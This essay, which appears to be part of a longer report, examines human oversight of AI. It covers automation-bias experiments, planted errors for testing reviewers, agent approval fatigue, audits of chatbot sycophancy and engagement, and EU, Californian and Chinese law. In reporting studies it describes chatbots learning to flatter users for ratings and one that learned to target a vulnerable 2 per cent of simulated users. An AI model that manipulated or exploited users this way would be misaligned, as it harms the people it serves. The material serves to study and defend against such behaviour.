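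In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to each classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. Half the participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it.

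Answering first didn't help. Accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent across both groups, and in the last block it was 52 per cent among those who had answered first and 65 per cent among the others. That gap is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because it comes from ten recordings and 24 people per group. Although the researchers had mismatched the sound and the picture in that block as an extra clue that something was wrong, only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

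The initial answers of those who answered first didn't become significantly less accurate, but these participants lost confidence in them. One reason may be that Schlicker and colleagues had told everyone that the AI was 96 per cent accurate. Suppose a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time and makes her mistakes independently of the AI's. If she believes the 96 per cent figure, then whenever the two disagree she should conclude:

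Chance that the AI is right = (0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 89%

So she accepts the AI's answer. If she knew that the AI's accuracy had dropped to 50 per cent, the same calculation would give 25 per cent, and she would keep her own answer. Recording her answer first shows her that she and the AI disagree, but she also needs an up-to-date idea of how reliable the AI is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise suggests that helping users form accurate expectations of a system could reduce automation bias.

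Designers can also prompt users with questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the tasks included a deliberate error. Before deciding whether the work was ready, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group got no questions.

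The paper concludes that the questions about assumptions worked best, but its two analyses conflict, so we can't yet say that either kind of question helps. Participants accepted fewer errors with the assumption questions than with the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than with no questions. In the analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct judgement were lower with the assumption questions than with none. By that estimate, someone with a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly without questions would have about a 40 per cent chance with them. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a safeguard by its users' ratings.

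Other studies have had similarly disappointing results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse or contributed to "alert fatigue" among doctors.

Many of these experiments used online participants with little at stake, but doctors in a study by Schlicker and colleagues also followed bad advice on a medical task. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks like those in their real jobs. The gap in the evidence is larger for chatbots, because these trials tested separate decisions and *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence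 against manipulation in a long conversation.

### Why explanations and warnings often fail

People often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that an AI is competent, even though explanations are meant to help them find its mistakes. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

Explanations help when they make an answer quick to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Suppose the café owner's assistant recommends an oven and explains that it needs 9 kilowatts and her kitchen can supply 12. She can compare both figures with the labels on the oven and the fuse box, whereas an explanation that the oven "balances cost and performance" would give her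 nothing to check.

General warnings are easy to add but do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't weaken the effect of the specific falsehoods they read. A warning under every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

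Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people caught more errors on three kinds of task after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. The café owner would learn more from a warning that the AI is "often out of date on local tax rules" than from a general disclaimer. But to write such a warning, the developer has to know where its system fails and be willing to tell customers.

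### Organising the work

Interfaces can't do much for someone who has been approving an agent's actions for six hours. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for keeping overseers effective, many of which employers would have to introduce. They didn't test these measures themselves. The table shows where the evidence for the main ones comes from.

| Measure | Where the evidence comes from |
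|---|---|
| Recording one's own answer first, delays, advice only on request | Borrowed from medicine, then tested with AI, with mixed results |
| Questions about assumptions or alternatives | Tested with AI, without a clear benefit |
| Asking for approval only when an action matters | Proposed for AI agents |
| Regular practice without AI | Proposed, with some indirect evidence from AI users |
| Rotation between tasks | Borrowed from research on people who monitor automated systems |
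| Enforced breaks | Borrowed from studies of sustained attention |
| Sharing long tasks between shifts | Borrowed from aviation, where rules limit pilots' hours |
| Planted errors | Borrowed from airport X-ray screening, and used with AI in research |
| Keeping reviewers separate from those who gain by approval | Proposed in research on human oversight |

The most direct way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people to review only consequential actions. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and the overseer has 20 minutes, she can give each request six seconds. If it asks only about the five actions that spend money or delete records, she has four minutes for each. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent finish a whole unit of work and show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, such as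 whether an invoice adds up. Limiting review in this way is risky because someone has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and an agent can do a lot of damage through a series of small steps.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills people need to check its work. Ul Alam cites research suggesting that alternating between assisted and unassisted work can limit the harm from delegating too much to AI. In one essay-writing study with 54 participants, people who first wrote unaided and then switched to ChatGPT did better than those who used it throughout. This supports learning to do a task before automating it, but an employer can't use it to decide how often an experienced accountant should do the accounts without AI.

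Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, so it can give them practice as well as relief from monotony. Breaks and shorter shifts only reduce fatigue, and the people who tested Claude Code's commands missed most of the dangerous ones even when they weren't tired.

Role separation is meant to keep approval away from people with a motive to overlook errors. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of proposals her team sends out shouldn't approve the AI's drafts, because every error she finds costs her money. An independent reviewer has less reason to overlook errors, unless the company judges him by how many drafts he clears in an hour. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore also remove such targets and reward careful reviewing. They point out that role separation, breaks and rotation don't rely on a reviewer to notice that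 his own judgement is slipping. That is a good reason to try them, but it isn't evidence that they work with AI agents.

### Planted errors

An employer can test whether reviewers catch mistakes in AI output by inserting known errors and counting how many they flag. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to process invoices. The firm plants 40 errors, such as a wrong tax rate, and its reviewers catch 26. During the same period, they flag 13 real errors.

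Catch rate = 26 / 40 = 65%

Real errors present = real errors caught / catch rate = 13 / 0.65 = 20

So about 7 real errors got through. With only 40 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for the catch rate is roughly 50 to 80 per cent. A rate of 80 per cent would mean that about 3 of 16 real errors got through, and a rate of 50 per cent would mean about 13 of 26. The true range is wider still, because chance also affected how many real errors the reviewers caught.

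The estimate also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the planted ones are easier, and reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the real ones, about 20 real errors got through instead of 7. People tend to invent the kinds of error they already know about, so the firm would do better to plant real mistakes that reviewers missed and that came to light later. Reviewers may also look harder when they know about the test, in which case the firm would overestimate how well they normally do.

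Researchers can test how well people check an AI system by deliberately including wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists, and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. A department that measures only the overall share of errors its staff catch could miss a gap like this. Real products may be wrong much less often than this simulated one, so the figures don't show how many errors reach patients.

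Planted errors could also protect training data. If a reviewer missed most of the planted errors one afternoon, the developer could leave out her approvals from that afternoon when training the next version. This would help keep careless approvals from training the model to produce output that is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar test for the agent itself, such as asking it to summarise a deleted file to see whether it admits that it can't.

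### Surveillance, gaming and lost time

Employers can watch for other signs of declining attention, such as reviews getting shorter while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate employees.

Catch rates on planted errors would be a poor way to rate individual reviewers. If a reviewer sees only ten planted errors, a catch rate of 65 per cent has a confidence interval of roughly 35 to 95 per cent. A manager who ranked staff on such figures would mostly be rewarding luck. The firm would do better to pool the results for a whole team, which makes them more reliable, and use them to change workloads.

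Once pay depends on a measure, people learn to game it. A reviewer judged by time spent can leave a document open without reading it, and one judged by the number of objections can raise trivial ones. If errors are planted to test reviewers, colleagues can tell each other which ones are fake. Even without gaming, the measures are ambiguous, because reviewers may object less often when the agent has improved. Planted errors help resolve this ambiguity by directly testing whether a reviewer still catches mistakes.

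These practices take time. A 30-second wait before each of 60 answers a day adds up to half an hour. Someone also has to write the planted errors, keep a list of them and remove any that reviewers miss. Otherwise, the accounting firm will send out 14 invoices with errors it planted itself.

### Where friction is worth imposing

The figures from Buçinca and colleagues give a rough idea of when forcing is worthwhile. For every 100 questions on which the AI was wrong, forcing produced 19 more correct answers. For every 100 on which the AI was right, it seems to have produced about 5 fewer. If every mistake matters equally, forcing improves results only when the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. If following bad advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.6 per cent. These thresholds don't account for the time forcing takes, and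 they would differ for other tasks, but they suggest reserving it for decisions where a wrong answer would do serious harm or be hard to undo.

The person also has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' study gained nothing from committing to an answer that they later gave up. The researchers suggest that hospitals and manufacturers check the combined records of many patients for system failures that individuals can't reliably spot. For instance, a sudden fall in the share of abnormal results could reveal a fault.

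Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in healthcare and law to tolerate friction, but says that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. A company like Chai, whose users cut their conversations short after even a one-second delay, is unlikely to introduce a 30-second wait voluntarily.

One compromise is to interrupt only the people who need it. Buçinca's group at Harvard has built a system that uses test questions to estimate how heavily someone relies on the AI, then intervenes more with those who rely on it most. Another is to let users choose in advance which decisions should trigger a pause. The café owner doesn't need one before her assistant suggests a name for a sandwich, but she might be glad of one before it commits her to a five-year lease, particularly if the assistant also shows her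 the rent beside last month's takings.

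## External audits and legal duties

A company that profits from engagement has little reason to publish evidence that engagement harms its users. Outside auditors could look for that evidence, but they would have to answer three questions.

| Question | Best evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which signals trained or selected the system? | Training records, A/B results and the reasons for each launch | Approval can enter indirectly, for instance through example answers written by a model that had learned to flatter |
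| How does the system behave with different users? | Test conversations with many kinds of user | The test users may lack the traits that the system responds to |
| How do users change over time? | A panel of users followed for months, with a comparison group | The people most affected may drop out |

It takes separate evidence to show that a chatbot flatters users, that its developer trained it on thumbs-up ratings, and that someone came to harm.

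### Training records and launch decisions

OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training GPT-4o, but an auditor with the training records could find this out. The weight alone would reveal little, because the weight at which training starts to favour flattery depends on how well the quality score detects bad answers. A better test is to train two copies of the model, one with the clicks and one without, and compare them. This would be expensive for a large model, although the company could reduce the cost by repeating only the last stage of training.

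Launch decisions are easier to examine. Suppose a company has launched ten updates, each chosen from several candidates. If it chose the candidate with the best return rate nine times, including five times when another was more accurate, then it selects for retention, whatever its stated policy. An auditor needs the results for both the launched and the rejected candidates to see this.

### Following users over time

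Suppose the share of an assistant's users who would rather take a personal problem to it than to a friend rises from 20 per cent in January to 27 per cent in July. The assistant may have changed them, or everyone may have grown more used to AI. If the share rises from 20 to 25 per cent among people using a less flattering version, the extra flattery accounts for about 2 of the 7 points. The company or the researchers have to assign the versions at random, because lonely people might otherwise choose the more flattering one.

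For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a simple two-group comparison needs roughly:

People per group = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction, takes about 390 people per group, or 560 if 30 per cent drop out. An academic team could run a study of that size. Detecting an effect of 0.03, about the size of the drop in polarisation that Stray and colleagues found, takes more than 17,000 per group even without dropouts. Few outsiders could afford such a study, but a company with millions of users could run one by leaving a random group on an older version.

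### What current tests measure

In the simplest tests of sycophancy, an evaluator asks factual questions, disputes the model's correct answers and counts how often the model changes them. These tests are easy to score, but they miss flattery about quarrels, plans and feelings, where there is often no agreed answer.

Rehani and colleagues' scale covers those conversations. A reader rates eight statements about a chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it questioned the user's assumptions. Language models can also do the rating, and in the last of the team's studies the models' ratings distinguished a chatbot instructed to flatter from one instructed to challenge. It would be harder to detect a smaller difference, such as an update that is slightly more flattering than its predecessor. The scale also can't separate deserved from undeserved agreement, because it doesn't measure whether the user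 was right. And since people who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic, a company could improve its score by making its chatbot colder.

Tests of manipulative design often count features. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes a checklist of 55 questions about features such as autoplay and falsely urgent notifications, each answered with a traffic-light rating. Researchers found at least 40 addiction-promoting features on both Instagram and TikTok. The checklist records which features an app has, but not how each affects people, so an app could remove ten minor features, keep the one that matters most and look better. Failing any app that has a single manipulative feature would be even less informative. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC,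 cites a 2022 study in which 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps had at least one "dark pattern", a design that tricks or pressures people.

Chatbots need different tests because their replies can be manipulative. Kran and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025) uses 660 prompts to test a model for six kinds of misbehaviour, including flattering users and posing as a friend to keep them talking. Other language models judge the answers. The benchmark can compare many models quickly, but it misses behaviour that appears only after a long conversation.

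*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support users' agency, meaning their ability to direct their own lives. It scores whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and keeps social boundaries. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single total would have hidden their main weakness. The benchmark measures whether an assistant offers support, not whether the user becomes more capable. Users may also have good reason not to want a lesson, for example when they need a formula in a hurry.

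A developer can train a model to pass any published test, so auditors need to keep some of their prompts secret.

### Why 100 test users can miss the problem

Average scores can look normal while a system treats a small group badly, as when Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target 2 per cent of its simulated users. If a share p of users gets different treatment and an auditor draws n test users at random, then:

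Chance of including none of them = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of users belong to the group (p = 0.02) and the auditor uses 100 test users (n = 100), the chance of including no one from the group is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member, the auditor needs 149 test users, of whom about three will belong to the group on average.

Including them may not be enough, because a system that behaves badly in half of its conversations with the group will look normal in the other half. If the auditor holds one conversation with each test user, she then needs 299 test users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. She also has to recognise it, and a single case of bad advice among 299 conversations looks like an ordinary mistake.

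An auditor can do much better by choosing test users deliberately. If she makes one in five of them vulnerable, 14 are enough for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. She can also send the same request from pairs of users who differ in one respect, such as whether they mention being lonely, and compare the answers. But she has to guess which traits matter. Williams and colleagues' chatbot identified its targets even when they weren't described as gullible, so she should vary how users write as well as what their profiles contain.

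Auditors would have to guess less if they had records of real conversations and their ratings, which only the company has. Some users rate bad advice highly, so an auditor could start by looking for harm in the highest-rated conversations.

### Privacy and company control

Conversations with chatbots can contain medical details, confessions and other people's secrets, so companies have good reasons not to share them with outside auditors. Privacy restrictions limited even Sharma and colleagues, whose study of Claude was in effect an internal audit, to analysing single conversations. To learn whether someone becomes more dependent over six months, researchers have to link that person's conversations, which makes the person easier to identify.

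External auditors can recruit volunteers to share their chats, but volunteers may be unusually careful or enthusiastic. Auditors can also test a model through the company's paid developer interface, but that version may lack the consumer app's memory and hidden instructions, which can affect how much the model flatters users.

As a compromise, the auditor could write the analysis and the company could run it on its own records, releasing only totals. The auditor would then have to trust that the records are complete. She could check this by holding some conversations from test accounts and seeing whether they show up in the results.

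Companies can still refuse an external audit, choose sympathetic researchers or change the product halfway through. A law could limit this, but existing laws differ greatly in what they give outsiders access to.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who can inspect the training target? | Who has to measure effects on users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ban on manipulation in force, human-oversight duties postponed | Authorities, on request | Developers of the most powerful models, as part of assessing serious risks |
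| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Regulators and, to some extent, approved researchers, for very large platforms | The platforms, in yearly risk assessments |
| California's companion-chatbot law | In force | Nobody, except perhaps through a lawsuit | Nobody |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | The regulator, under the 2025 draft | Providers, under the 2025 draft |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | The Commission, if it investigates a company | Nobody, under the duty on addictive features |

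### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To prove a breach, an authority must also show that the technique:

- appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision
- leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

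A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

The ban can apply even if nobody meant to build a manipulative system. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings in training. But the threshold for harm is high, though persuading someone to stop taking essential medicine could meet it. Lowering someone's satisfaction with their friends by a fifth of a point would hardly count. The second condition also requires comparing what the person did with what they would have done otherwise, which a transcript alone can't show.

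Annex XI provides the Act's most direct access to the training target. It requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, to record "what the model is designed to optimise for", among other details. The EU's AI Office can request these records, but the public can't. It isn't clear that the records would cover a product team's later choice between versions based on how often users return. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, which include harmful manipulation under the code of practice that many of them follow.

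Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, reject their output, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. This comes close to requiring that scrutiny work in practice, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test this by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch. A company might try to comply by warning overseers about automation bias, but general warnings do little. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot that advises a café owner on her lease would not normally count as high-risk.

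### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders the widest access. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, regulators can make these companies explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission's rules list A/B test results as one example of the data researchers can request. A platform can ask for a request to be changed if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security.

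Researchers could therefore obtain something close to a panel study with a comparison group, if the platform has run suitable experiments. But the Act was written for services that host or find other people's content, and a chatbot that talks privately with one person doesn't fit either description well. A search function or a public feed of chatbot characters would fit better.

The Commission has begun to apply the Act to engagement features. On 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and that a fine could reach 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports similar preliminary findings against Facebook and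 Instagram in July. The companies can contest such findings before any final decision.

The Commission objected to TikTok's combination of endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to a Polish report, Spider's Web's *Unia uderza w uzależniające aplikacje. Skończy się bezmyślne przewijanie* (2026), the Commission cited the time minors spent on TikTok at night and how often users opened the app. These figures alone can't show that people wanted to stop. The Commission's criticism of the existing safeguards was stronger, because users could easily dismiss the time limits and parents needed time and knowledge to use the parental controls. It suggested turning off endless scrolling after a certain time and imposing more effective breaks, including at night.

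In *Policy Brief DFA*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the Act's scope and enforcement are still insufficient to prevent harm from design. Smaller companion apps, for example, fall below the threshold of 45 million users, even if they press people hard to stay.

### California and China

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

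These are useful protections in an emergency, but a count of referrals doesn't show whether the chatbot made people lonelier or more dependent. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and required third-party audits, but legislators removed both provisions. People harmed by a violation can sue, and a court might then order a company to disclose how it trained its chatbot. That could reveal what the chatbot was trained to optimise for, but only in a single case and years after the training.

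China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further than the Californian law by covering providers' design aims as well as their services' features. It prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It also required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. Larger services had to report to the regulator on matters such as how long people used them.

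A ban on making user dependence a design goal comes closest to regulating the training target. But a reward for return visits can produce dependence even if no engineer sets it as a goal, so an inspector would have to examine the reward. Monitoring dependence also requires the provider to watch users' emotional states closely, and a company or government could use that information for other purposes.

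### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on it. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the term "addictive design" had not appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on protecting minors.

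Article 17 names features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, which reward people for returning daily. Companies would mainly have to let users switch these features off. techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a guide from a British industry association, adds that the controls must be clear and easy to use, and that the KIDS Act would take priority where the two overlap.

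Two other provisions could matter more for systems that people don't pay for. The proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). An authority could then act against a practice that keeps people scrolling even if they never buy anything. Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. That ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

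The proposal seems to cover at least some chatbots. Before it was published, the Chinese news report *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (东方财富网, 2026) described a draft covering AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says that Article 17 of the published text includes "certain AI interactions". A companion chatbot that begs users not to leave would be an obvious candidate for coverage. An assistant that praises every business plan is a harder case, because it may not simulate a relationship or prolong the conversation.

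It's also unclear what the switch would turn off. A company can disable a daily streak with one line of code, but a tendency to flatter is spread through much of what a model has learned. The company could offer different instructions or a differently trained model, but someone would then have to test whether the flattery had stopped. Article 17 would give users a switch without requiring the company to stop training on engagement or to measure the effects on people who leave the feature on.

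The Commission would gain powers to investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. It might examine training records in an investigation, but only after someone has given it a reason to suspect a breach. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

According to techUK, Article 26 would make consumers choose expressly whether an AI agent needs their permission before it enters into a contract. That would protect people from purchases they never agreed to, but it might not protect those who have stopped reading the requests they approve.

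### What industry objects to

The US technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that "addictive design" is a made-up category. It says that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. It adds that books and television might also count as addictive if the standard were "excessive" use.

The criticism of the word "addiction" is fair, and the trials of feeds and chatbots don't amount to a diagnosis, but a law against trapping people doesn't need one. As the model of Kleinberg and colleagues suggests, a platform could compare how long people stay with how long they meant to. An hour of reading isn't excessive for someone who meant to read for an hour. If lawmakers defined excessive use this way, they would answer much of ITIF's objection and give auditors something to measure.

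Companies also say that existing law is enough. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok all took this position in the public consultation. The industry association CCIA likewise complains of overlap in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026). This argument is reasonable for social media, since the Commission brought its cases against TikTok and Meta under the Digital Services Act, but it is weaker for services outside that Act. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group EDRi, concedes that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but says that having to prove unfairness through complex assessments has let such practices spread.

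### Who has to press the switch?

Critics of the opt-out want addictive features to be off by default. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who says that an off switch hidden in the settings places "all the responsibility on the user". Her Social Democratic group wants companies to get the user's explicit consent before activating such features. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, called the opt-out a "historic mistake".

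The Commission considered switching the features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Yet Spider's Web reports that the Commission had itself suggested default-off settings to Meta in the Digital Services Act case. In the consultation on the new law, which drew more than 7,500 responses, 58 per cent of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design favoured an opt-in, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. People who answer a consultation care more than most about the subject, so other users may not agree.

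The better default depends on what people want and how many of them change their settings. Suppose 30 out of 100 users would, on reflection, want autoplay off, and only 10 per cent of people change a setting they dislike. Then 27 people keep a feature they don't want if autoplay starts on, while 63 go without one they want if it starts off. On these numbers the Commission's choice is better, and it remains better until half of users would want autoplay off.

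However, companies would eagerly promote a switch that turns autoplay on, but gain nothing by advertising one that turns it off. If half of those who want autoplay then turn it on, default-off becomes the better rule once about 36 per cent of users would rather not have it. Companies might also nag people to opt in, as many websites do with cookies, although the proposal would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

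An off switch is also less useful when the system changes what its users want. After three reassuring sessions, the café owner no longer wants hard questions, so she has no reason to look for a setting that would bring them back. If the assistant had to ask her before the first session, her answer would at least record what she wanted before it could change her mind.
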